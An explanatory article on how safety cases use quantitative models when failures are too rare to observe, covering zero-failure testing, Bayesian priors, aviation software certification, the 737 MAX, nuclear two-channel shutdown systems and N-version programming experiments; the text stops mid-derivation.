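# Quantitative models as evidence in safety cases when failures are too rare to observe

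## Why rare failures leave safety cases short of data

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. They then follow its spread to cars, healthcare, high-rise buildings and, most recently, AI. Typically, the company that builds or runs the system writes the case, and a regulator or independent assessor judges whether it is sound.

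In many of these fields, the failures that matter most are so rare that no affordable amount of testing would produce one. A reactor's emergency shutdown software, for example, may never face a real emergency. The people who write its safety case then have plenty of evidence that nothing has gone wrong so far, but very little about how often something would. They turn to quantitative models, which are calculations or simulations that estimate the probability of failure without counting failures directly. Engineers have argued for decades over how much a safety case can rely on such a probability.

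### From claims to numbers

A safety case contains a claim (the system is safe enough in some stated respect), evidence such as test results and operating records, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. The argument is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published outline of a safety case for an AI system because it gives evidence for the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the two.

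A safety case most needs to justify trust in its evidence when that evidence is that something did not happen. If a red team (people employed to attack a system and find its weaknesses) fails to break a safeguard, the safeguard may be strong or the team may be weak. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that a safety case therefore needs to argue why an unsuccessful search should be trusted, for instance by showing that the team was capable and had good reason to try hard. A test record with no failures is the same sort of evidence. In *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, which includes nuclear regulators and their technical advisers from nine countries, starts from the view that tests of the finished code are not enough to support a software safety case. The task force also wants evidence about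 how the developers worked and how competent they were.

To quantify a claim, engineers first choose a measure that suits the system's job. For a system that acts only when something else goes wrong, such as a reactor's shutdown system, the natural measure is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails the next time it has to act. For a system that controls a dangerous process continuously, it is the failure rate per hour, mile or other unit of operation. The choice takes some judgement. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour.

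Software does not wear out, and a program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time. The randomness in its failures comes from the order in which inputs arrive. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe this with an operational profile, which gives the probability of each possible input turning up in use. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the program fails on an input drawn at random from that profile. A program therefore has a pfd only under a given profile, and two users of identical software can see very different reliability.

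According to *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the lowest probability of failure on demand (pfd) that anyone can currently justify claiming for a single computer-based safety system is 1 in 10,000.

### The zero-failure calculation

Suppose a tester wants to demonstrate a pfd below 1 in 10,000 and hopes to see no failures at all. If the pfd is p, a single demand succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n independent demands all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester supposes that the claim is false, so that p is 1 in 10,000 or worse, and keeps going until an unbroken run of successes would be too lucky to believe. At 99% confidence, "too lucky" means a probability of at most 1%:

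(1 − 0.0001)^n ≤ 0.01, which gives n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.9999, or about 46,000 demands.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the rule simplifies to n ≈ 4.6/p at 99% confidence and n ≈ 3/p at 95%. A claim ten times stricter therefore takes ten times as many demands.

The same reasoning applies to systems that run continuously. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of t hours without one is e^(−λt), so a tester needs about 4.6/λ failure-free hours to show with 99% confidence that the rate is below λ. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million hours therefore takes 4.6 million failure-free hours, or about 525 years on one machine. Civil aviation's figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is a thousand times stricter.

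How practical it is to test 46,000 demands depends on how quickly each one can be run. At five minutes each, they take 160 days. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli accept that testers could verify even extreme reliability in a system that rarely receives inputs in service and can be tested quickly on the bench. Few systems are like that. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, and no laboratory can test it at a rate far enough above that to verify extreme reliability.

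The 99% means that a system with a pfd of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass the test about once in a hundred tries. The probability that this particular system is good enough also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test.

### What has to be true of the tests

The calculation takes three lines, and nearly all the difficulty is in its assumptions. The test demands must be representative of those in service and independent of each other, with the same probability of failure on each. The system must not change during or after the test, and the testers or their tools must recognise every failure.

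Ladkin and Littlewood hold that test data are representative only if the test profile is identical to the operational one, and they give an example of why a "very similar" profile is not enough. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, which a special combination of inputs switches on and in which the normal function stops working. The developer's records of past operation omit that combination as irrelevant to ordinary use. If a new customer's plant occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, even though the customer's inputs otherwise match the historical ones. Dependencies on the environment can also go unnoticed. The developers of one application assured its assessors that it did not use GPS, but when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

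Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, go further and doubt that the method suits most software, since most programs keep some memory of what they did before. They imagine a program that works 65,535 times in a row and then fails because a counter overflows. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it is started on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without trouble and then fails on 29 February 2020.

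By the zero-failure rule, 65,535 successes support a probability of failure on demand below about 1 in 14,000 at 99% confidence. This is true of the counter's long-run average, since it fails once in 65,536 demands. The mistake is to treat that average as the probability of failure on the next demand, which is 1 in this case and is the probability that matters for a safety system. A fault tied to the calendar would also affect every copy on the same day.

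Ladkin and Littlewood restrict the method to systems whose design makes the assumption reasonable. Some nuclear protection systems return to a fixed starting state after each demand, so one demand cannot affect the next. Even then, somebody has to prove that the reset always works or detect every occasion when it does not. These systems include some of those for which the numbers matter most, though sceptics see them as a narrow exception.

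The requirement that the system stay unchanged becomes a problem when a test finds a fault, because the engineers will want to repair it, and the repaired program is a new program. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any change unless someone can justify keeping the old data. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be.

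The least obvious assumption is that the tester can reliably recognize failures. Butler and Finelli observe that a tester must decide whether every output was correct, which often takes longer than producing the output. One failure can also mask another. If the tester misses half of all failures, 46,000 apparent successes support only a probability of failure on demand twice as high as the tester believes.

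### Chance, doubt and prior belief

Even someone who knew a program's probability of failure on demand (pfd) exactly could not say whether it would fail on the next demand. This is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance in the system's behaviour. In practice nobody knows the pfd exactly, and doubt about its value, or about the reasoning that produced it, is epistemic uncertainty. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argue in *Confidence* that safety assessors had long neglected epistemic uncertainty.

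Bayesian statistics represents such doubt as a probability distribution, called the prior before the evidence comes in and the posterior afterwards. Suppose an assessor thinks a program's pfd is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The program then handles 3,000 representative demands without failure. The probability of this result is 97% if the program has the better pfd and 5% if it has the worse one. Bayes' theorem weights each prior probability by how probable the result would be if that pfd were correct, so the probability of the worse pfd falls from 50% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.97), or about 5%. The overall chance of failure on the next demand drops from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 17,000, and five-sixths of the remaining chance comes from the possibility that the program has the worse pfd. An assessor who began 90% sure of the worse pfd would still give it a probability of 32% after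 the same tests.

A strict reliability claim depends mostly on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if an observer with no prior knowledge sees a program run for a time t₀ without failure, the observer should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving a further time t. After a thousand hours without failure, the program therefore has an even chance of surviving the next thousand. Anyone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million from the start. Conservative Bayesian inference, a later technique, uses the least favourable prior that fits the few beliefs an assessor can justify.

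Small doubts also raise the average estimate of a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) more than intuition suggests. Bloomfield and colleagues asked twelve specialists to judge the pfd of a safety function. Three were deeply sceptical, but the main group was about 90% confident that the pfd was below 1 in 100. That group's average estimate was still 1 in 100, because the remaining 10% of its belief was on much higher values.

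### Counting for a claim and counting against it

Because very low failure rates are impractical to measure by counting failures, safety cases use several kinds of model. Some, like the zero-failure calculation, infer a failure rate from a period of operation without failures. Others calculate the probability of an accident from the failure probabilities of components, which engineers can measure separately. Simulations test a system, or a model of it, in many artificial situations, including dangerous ones that rarely occur in real operation. Tail extrapolation fits a curve to moderately bad events, which are common enough to observe, and extends it to worse ones. Where there are no measurements, analysts combine probability estimates from specialists.

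Any of these models can count against a safety claim in two ways. It can show that the evidence offered could not have established the claim. Suppose a developer presents 10,000 failure-free demands as proof of a pfd below 1 in 10,000. By the formula, a system with exactly that pfd has a 37% chance of producing the same record, and one with twice that pfd has a 14% chance. The system may be excellent, but these tests do not establish that. A model can also show that the observed events would be very improbable if the claim were true. If the pfd were really 1 in 10,000, three failures in 1,000 representative demands would have a probability of roughly 1 in 6,500, and most people would give up the claim.

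A model can also support a safety claim, but only if its assumptions hold, and those assumptions need much stronger justification than when the model is used against the claim. A critic who argues that the evidence is too thin can grant the developer every convenient assumption. Butler and Finelli do this when they assume a constant probability of failure, because if testing is impracticable even then, a probability that varies over time only makes matters worse. The developer cannot do this, because a false assumption may be the reason the system looks safe. The data may not reveal the error, since a run without failures looks the same whether the system is sound or the tests missed its weak point. Refutation also has conditions, since three failures under deliberately harsh tests would be weak evidence about ordinary use.

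Bloomfield and colleagues calculate how confident an expert would need to be in an argument that a system is reliable enough. Suppose a plant needs a system that fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, and the expert has an argument that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 1 in 10,000. Let x be the expert's doubt about that argument. In the worst case, a system for which the argument is wrong fails every time, so the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as x + (1 − x)/10,000. To keep this below 1 in 1,000, the expert must be 99.91% confident in the argument, even though its conclusion is ten times better than the plant requires. For a requirement of 1 in 100,000, the necessary confidence exceeds 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express such confidence, or that others would believe them if they did. The worst-case assumption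 is harsh, and 91% confidence would be enough if the expert could be certain that the true pfd was no worse than 1 in 100, but that bound would also need to be justified.

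## Flight-control software: one failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators grade each way an aircraft system can fail by the harm it could do. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. Manufacturers have to show that no such failure is expected in the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type, which means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The guidance allows "hazardous" failures up to about once in ten million hours, and "major" ones, which significantly reduce safety margins, up to about once in 100,000.

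A limit of one failure in a billion hours, or 114,000 years, is reasonable for a fleet, though it sounds absurd for one machine. Littlewood and Strigini point out that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years with a failure rate at this limit, there is about a one-in-ten chance that at least one of them suffers the failure. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, so the total risk to the fleet is higher.

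Rushby (2011) also gives a historical basis for the figure in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. Before aircraft relied heavily on software, they had roughly one serious accident per million hours, and failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of these. If an aircraft has ten such systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, then keeping to the old accident rate means limiting each condition to a rate of one in a billion hours.

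In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators applied this number to hardware but exempted software faults, even though passengers face the risk from both. If the requirement came from a risk analysis of the whole aircraft, it has to cover design errors too, and someone has to show that the software meets it. Littlewood and Strigini investigated whether anyone could show this, as did Butler and Finelli separately.

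### A billion hours of testing

By the zero-failure calculation, 99% confidence requires 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini prefer to estimate the probability that a program will run for its next *t* hours without failing, given the test results and the assessor's prior beliefs. They assume a constant but unknown failure rate λ and describe the assessor's uncertainty about it with a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(*a*−1) e^(−*b*λ). This prior is roughly equivalent to having seen *a* failures in *b* hours.

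If the program then runs for t₀ hours without failing, an event with probability e^(−λt₀), Bayes' theorem gives another gamma distribution, with b + t₀ in place of b. Averaging the survival probability e^(−λt) over this distribution gives the result:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a

Complete ignorance is hard to express in this form. The usual approach is to set a and b close to zero, but after a test without failures this gives a distribution that cannot be scaled to add up to one. Littlewood and Strigini instead treat all failure rates as equally plausible at the start, which means a = 1 and b = 0. The formula then reduces to t₀/(t₀ + t), so a median time to failure of a billion hours requires a billion hours of testing without failure. They concede that this prior is rather unrealistic. A different prior would change the answer somewhat, but not enough to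 close the gap of several orders of magnitude between the requirement and any feasible test.

In their example of a million-hour median after a thousand-hour test, one prior that gives this result has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. Before the test, an assessor with that prior already gives the program a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours, and the test adds only four percentage points. With a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, the chance before the test is 49.9%.

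Under the formula, a short test can raise confidence more if the assessor starts out believing that the program is either visibly bad or almost perfect, as engineers sometimes have reason to. With a = 0.1004 and b = 4.9, the assessor initially gives the program only a 29% chance of surviving a million hours and a 41% chance of failing within the first thousand. If it survives a thousand-hour test, the 29% rises to 50%. The assessor still needs a basis other than the test for the initial 29%.

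### Debugging and its diminishing returns

In practice, programs fail during testing and their developers repair them. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the improvement in the times between successive failures, then extend it to estimate how reliable the program is after the latest repair. Littlewood and Strigini consider these models the most mature technique in the field, and often accurate when the reliability target is modest.

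They give an example from the testing of a command and control system. The times below are in seconds, a unit that Littlewood (2000) supplies when he reprints the data in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*.

| Failures so far | Total test time (s) | Estimated mean time to next failure (s) | Test time ÷ mean time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
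| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

After almost 21 hours of testing and 130 failures, the model's estimate of the mean time to the next failure was less than 18 minutes. Between the first row and the last, test time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

The likely reason is that faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Those that cause frequent failures show up early, and removing them improves reliability a great deal. The remaining faults take longer to find, and each repair helps less. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood found that improvement also levelled off in a system already in operational use, which was still failing about once every 100 hours after several hundred failures.

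Butler and Finelli calculate how long debugging would take to reach aviation's target if each repair kept cutting the probability of failure by about the same factor. They use six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second and may fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion needs a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continues, the program reaches that level after 23 repairs. The 23rd bug would appear only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so the expected wait for it is 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the expected wait for the last bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

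This calculation favors the growth model because it assumes that a trend observed over six repairs holds for 17 more. Butler and Finelli also consider a much slower system, with one input a minute, and assume that testers can run it at a thousand times its normal speed. The last bug would then take 19 to 66 years to appear.

### A good record and models of the parts

A developer who cannot test the product for long enough might point to a method that has worked before. Suppose the developer has used the same method on n projects, and every product reached the required reliability. Littlewood and Strigini treat the projects as independent trials with the same unknown chance of success. An assessor with no prior knowledge of that chance should then give the next project a success probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. To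 reach 99.9%, the developer would need 998 successes in a row.

Littlewood and Strigini suspect that even this is optimistic, because software projects differ and nobody has a convincing measure of how much. They ask, for example, whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. The argument is also circular, because a project counts as a success only if its product turned out to be ultra-reliable, which nobody can know until the product has been in service for a very long time. Most methods therefore have few demonstrated successes. A good record followed by a long test without failures justifies more confidence than either does alone, but Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the improvement is not dramatic.

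A mathematical proof that a program is correct still leaves a chance of failure to estimate. The proof covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. The proof may also contain a mistake, in which case it gives no information about the failure rate.

Another approach is to model the system's internal structure and calculate its reliability from that of its parts. This works well for hardware that wears out. For software, Littlewood and Strigini object that analysts usually derive the model from the design, so it contains the same mistakes as the design. If the designers forgot a requirement, the model will omit it too.

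Butler and Finelli consider redundancy, the most promising use of such models. By this they mean separately written versions of one program that vote on each output. A redundant system fails when its parts fail together, so the probability of a joint failure must be as low as the target for the whole system, and measuring it takes just as much testing.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of a system's parts as if they fail independently can greatly understate the system's failure rate. Suppose each of three parts fails once in 100,000 hours, but joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely reveal no joint failures. Testers who took this as proof of independence would calculate a system failure rate of about 3 in ten billion hours, more than 300 times lower than the true rate.

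Butler and Finelli therefore think that experiments can discredit a model of this kind but cannot confirm it at the reliability aviation needs: "negative results are possible, but never positive results." They admit that someone might find a formula that needs only measurable quantities, but it would have to remove the joint-failure terms or make them negligible, and they see little prospect of that.

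### Certifying the process instead

Aviation regulators certify software without a failure probability. Manufacturers normally follow DO-178, guidelines from the standards body RTCA. Version B appeared in 1992, and version C, from 2012, mainly adds supplements to it. For version B, RTCA considered setting numerical requirements for software errors but decided against it because the available methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the necessary level.

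DO-178B instead lists 66 objectives for planning, reviewing, testing and documenting the software. According to Rushby, software whose failure could be catastrophic (Level A) must meet all 66, while software whose failure could be hazardous (Level B) must meet 65. On the FAA's scale, the tolerable failure rate is a hundred times lower for catastrophic failures than for hazardous ones, yet Level A adds only one objective. Counting objectives is a crude way to compare the levels, which also differ in how much of the checking an independent team must do. Rushby still considers the underlying puzzle real, because all the objectives concern whether the code is correct, and there is no accepted explanation of how more evidence of correctness produces a lower failure rate.

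DO-178B prescribes the evidence that a safety case would contain but does not state the argument, which causes trouble when a developer wants to use a newer technique. For example, one Level A objective requires tests, derived from the requirements, that exercise the logical conditions in the code very thoroughly. Its obvious purpose is good testing, but Rushby notes that it also forces developers to write detailed requirements and exposes code that no requirements-based test can reach. A developer who replaces these tests with another method could keep the first benefit and lose the other two without anyone noticing.

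In Littlewood and Strigini's blunter paraphrase, the authorities require a very low failure probability, admit that nobody can demonstrate it, and certify the software by some other, insufficient means. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) recalls that some readers called this a caricature. The FAA's own, more moderate reasoning is that exhaustive testing of complex, integrated systems is impossible or impractical, so manufacturers may use disciplined development to minimise errors, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. The FAA also treats numerical targets for hardware as aids to judgement, and meeting them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

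Rushby suggests a way to connect careful development with a failure rate. Software with no fault that could cause a safety failure will never have such a failure, however long it flies. The assessor can therefore estimate the probability that the software contains such a fault and the probability that it fails if it contains one. The chance of failure is at most the product of the two. Evidence about how the developers worked helps estimate the first probability, and testing helps estimate the second.

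Aircraft certification in effect assumes that imperfect software will fail, so the probability that the software is imperfect has to be as low as one in a billion. Rushby doubts that DO-178B achieves this. Judging by incidents in service, he thinks recent aircraft software may fail about once in ten million hours, or more often. If extensive testing of complete aircraft keeps the probability that imperfect software fails below 1 in 1,000, the probability that Level A software is imperfect would be about 1 in 10,000. These are rough guesses, and Rushby admits to simplifying, including by ignoring the difference between failures per demand and failures per hour. But 1 in 10,000 is a far more believable claim for good engineering practice than one in a billion.

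### Whether software should have a number at all

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini described engineers they respected who would give up probabilities for software entirely. These engineers thought that quantifying design faults was infeasible, and that demanding numbers wasted resources and tempted people to delude themselves. They were also dissatisfied with existing certification and wanted better practices instead of numbers. Others use the same premise to defend the existing system, arguing that DO-178B was right not to ask for a demonstration of one failure in a billion hours because nobody can give one.

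Littlewood and Strigini reply that the two groups cannot settle their disagreement without probabilities, because claiming that one set of practices is better than another means claiming that the systems it approves will have fewer accidents. They add that if a probabilistic analysis shows, before a flight-control system enters service, that there is little reason for confidence in it, this is a benefit of the method. Their reply is convincing about comparisons between practices but less so about absolute figures, because an assessor can have good reason to think one method safer than another and still have no idea whether either achieves a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

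In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much evidence a given claim needs at a given level of confidence. They left readers to judge whether they could obtain that evidence, which depends on the system. Many later writers took the paper to have set a ceiling on what anyone can claim for software, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini deny this, and call it absurd to apply the same limit to a few lines of code in a protection system and to a national air traffic control network.

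By 2011, fast and cheap computers had also made it feasible to simulate far longer tests than in 1993. The main doubts are then whether the simulated environment is realistic and whether the program that checks the outputs can recognise wrong ones. For systems whose required reliability still cannot be demonstrated, Littlewood and Strigini would rather authorities openly set a weaker requirement, at least for the first years of service. The decision to deploy would then be a political one about acceptable risk, and engineers would not have to overstate their evidence.

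### Fleet experience and the 737 MAX

Airliners have meanwhile built up a long service record, and for a long time it was reassuring. In 2000 Littlewood wrote that the records of recent civil aircraft had borne out the safety claims their makers made beforehand. In 2011 Rushby knew of no crash in passenger service that had been attributed to software error, though there had been one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents. Software had also saved many lives by improving ground-proximity warnings, which largely eliminated accidents in which disoriented pilots flew a sound aircraft into the ground. Such accidents had previously caused half of all aviation deaths.

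Even an excellent record falls short of the requirement. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years accumulates about 100 million hours. If none of them ever suffers a given catastrophic failure, the zero-failure rule supports a rate below about one in 22 million hours at 99% confidence, which is 46 times the required rate. Hours from other aircraft types add little unless those aircraft run the same software in the same conditions.

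A good record may also owe much to things other than the certification method. Rushby mentioned the industry's thorough accident investigations, its slow pace of change and the long experience of the few companies that build these systems. He worried that outsourcing was eroding that experience. He also noticed that essentially all known failures of flight software came from faulty requirements that the programmers had implemented correctly.

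The Boeing 737 MAX repeated this pattern with far worse consequences. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. A software function called MCAS, which read only one such sensor at a time, responded as Boeing had specified, by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

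In its safety assessment, Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure, assuming that pilots would recognise and counteract it within seconds. The FAA allows major failures to be ten thousand times as frequent as catastrophic ones, so the one-in-a-billion requirement never applied to this function in normal flight. Under an older safeguard, which needs no probabilities, the FAA (1988) told manufacturers to assume that any single component may fail on any flight and to ensure that no such failure prevents a safe landing. A design with one sensor could satisfy this rule only if the pilots always recovered.

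The fleet's record was enough to show that something was badly wrong. When regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019, airlines had been flying it for 22 months and Boeing had delivered fewer than 400. Even if all of them had flown 3,000 hours a year from the start, the fleet would have accumulated only about 2 million hours. If MCAS had met the requirement for catastrophic failures, the probability of two MCAS accidents in that time would have been about 1 in 500,000. An aircraft has perhaps a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and two accidents from any one of them might have drawn attention, but allowing for this raises the probability to only about 1 in 5,000. The two accidents are therefore strong evidence that MCAS did not meet the requirement, although even 100 million hours without an accident could not have confirmed that it did.

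The safety assessment depended on how pilots would react, and the FAA still considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew error. Its 2024 guidance lets analysts assume that pilots will respond correctly if they can recognise the failure and the response does not overload them. This assumption can hide a large error in the estimated crash rate. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and the aircraft crashes unless the pilots recover. Keeping crashes below one in a billion hours then requires pilots to fail in fewer than one in 10,000 emergencies. Demonstrating this would take 46,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, the same number of trials as for software. If pilots fail once in ten emergencies, the crash rate is a thousand times too high.

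Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. As Congress instructed, the FAA now emphasises in its guidance that manufacturers should clearly document certain failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them. Manufacturers should also verify that pilots will notice the warnings. Where pilots may not recognise a failure and respond in time, the manufacturer has to work out the consequences and decide which tasks or systems to change.

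## Nuclear reactor shutdown systems: combining two channels

Nuclear protection systems, unlike aircraft software, have to meet numerical targets. A protection system has to detect dangerous conditions in a reactor and shut the reactor down, which engineers call tripping it. Designers often provide two protection systems, or channels, that work in different ways. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either channel can trip the reactor, so the protection fails only if both fail on the same demand.

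Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe the two-channel shutdown system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on England's east coast. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages its spare components. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the channel needed only a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000 or better. The secondary channel is hardwired, does not depend on software, and does much less. Littlewood and Rushby think it might have been possible to claim that this channel had no design faults.

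The requirement for the two channels together was far stricter: Littlewood and Strigini gave it in 2011 as a pfd of 1 in 10 million. For the UK EPR, a newer reactor then proposed for Britain, they gave 1 in a billion.

Nobody could test a complete protection system to these levels. By the zero-failure calculation, showing a pfd of 1 in 10 million at 99% confidence takes 46 million demands, which is about 440 years of testing at five minutes per demand. Showing 1 in a billion takes 44,000 years. Real operation provides even less evidence. If a reactor had one genuine emergency a year for 60 years and the protection worked every time, this would support a pfd of only about 1 in 13 at the same confidence.

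Each channel can be tested separately, but multiplying their failure probabilities gives the probability that both fail only if the failures are independent. In that case, a primary channel that fails once in 1,000 demands and a secondary that fails once in 10,000 would both fail once in 10 million demands, the figure Sizewell B needed.

### What the regulator accepts

Under ONR's current guidance, published in 2023 and due for review in December 2026, inspectors should accept a pfd of no better than about 0.3 for a computer-based system unless the operator can justify a better figure. The justification has two parts, which ONR calls legs. The first shows that the developers worked to a high standard from specification to commissioning. For the second, a team independent of the suppliers examines the finished system. ONR highly recommends statistical testing, but wants the case for the software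 to rest mainly on other methods. Even with this evidence, ONR's limit of 1 in 10,000 for a single system applies, though it accepts that better techniques could one day justify a lower figure.

ONR is also wary of multiplying the risk reductions from separate computer systems. If an operator has three minor computer systems that each reduce a risk tenfold, inspectors should normally allow about a tenfold reduction for all three together, rather than a thousandfold, because it is hard to tell whether one software fault could defeat them all. If a plant needs several different protection systems for the most important safety functions and one uses computers, ONR expects at least one of the others not to use them.

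Several copies of the same program offer even less protection than different programs, since every copy contains the same faults. The ATLAS Consortium, which held workshops in 2022 for ONR-commissioned research, found that analysts often assume a software failure disables every redundant part running that software. It called this assumption conservative and asked for guidance on improving it. It also concluded that no single method can estimate software reliability accurately.

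The consortium also complained that analysts of whole plants usually enter best estimates for equipment but cautious figures for software, which can make software appear to dominate the risk when it does not. The confidence level alone makes a large difference. A run of 46,000 demands without a failure supports a pfd of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence, but about 1 in 66,000 at 50%.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

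Multiplying two channels' pfds is valid only if the channels fail independently, meaning that one channel's failure on a demand doesn't change the other's chance of failing on it. Supporters of N-version programming, the arrangement Butler and Finelli considered in which separately written programs vote, hoped to achieve this independence with software. Some expected the voting to make up for less thorough testing of each version.

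Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently. They gave students at two American universities a specification for part of a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students, who were not allowed to discuss the project with each other, wrote 27 programs. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because using the same set for all of them might have filtered out faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

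The programs were individually reliable, with six never failing and an average failure probability of 0.0007. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, whereas 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

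The effect on a two-channel system would depend on which versions were paired. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on 936. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about one input in 3 million. But version 20 failed on every input that version 8 failed on, so it would have been useless as a backup to version 8. Version 24, also from Irvine, failed on 260 inputs but never on the same one as version 8.

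About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Some of these came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer who used this test forgot to check for 180. This mistake made one version fail on 37 inputs and another on 231, including all of those 37. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused any of the shared faults. When they asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

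Having several versions still helped on average. According to figures Knight and Leveson published later, groups of three versions gave a wrong majority about 40 times in a million, roughly one-seventeenth of the average single version's failure rate. If the failures had been independent, it would have happened about once in a million.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked casually, that the acceptance tests were inadequate, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited a later UCLA experiment, in which teams followed stricter rules and wrote six versions in six programming languages. These teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was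 identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had never tested for independence. The team had counted identical faults, but a voting system fails when its versions fail on the same input, and different faults can cause that. In Knight and Leveson's own programs, some of the faults behind joint failures seemed unrelated and were in different parts of the code. They also argued that the UCLA experiment had allowed less diversity than theirs. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, whereas their six-page specification described only what the program had to do.

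Their best evidence came from a NASA experiment with 20 program versions, which were developed by a method close to UCLA's. One of the critics, John Kelly, was on the NASA team. After running the versions on 921,000 inputs, the team also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

A developer who multiplies failure probabilities needs evidence that the failures are independent, and the critics offered none. They were right that the programs were small and written by students, and Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result might not extend to other applications. The critics could reasonably have argued that diversity is useful even without independence. Littlewood and Rushby note that by 2012 Airbus's flight-control systems, which use diverse software, had been in operation for a very large number of hours with apparently no critical failure where diversity was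 used. This record is encouraging, but it does not show how much of the reliability came from diversity.

The cost of writing several versions of a program has long limited N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that large language models have made programs cheap enough that people are experimenting with many versions again. Versions written by one model may well share mistakes, so anyone who wants to multiply their failure rates would need to repeat Knight and Leveson's test.

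### How difficult demands cause joint failures

A model by Eckhardt and Lee explains why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Some demands are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x), the difficulty of demand x, be the probability of failure on x for a program picked at random from all those a given development process might produce. The average pfd of these programs is E(θ), the mean difficulty over the operational profile.

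On any one demand, two separately developed programs do fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all demands gives the probability of joint failure:

E(θ²) = (E(θ))² + Var(θ)

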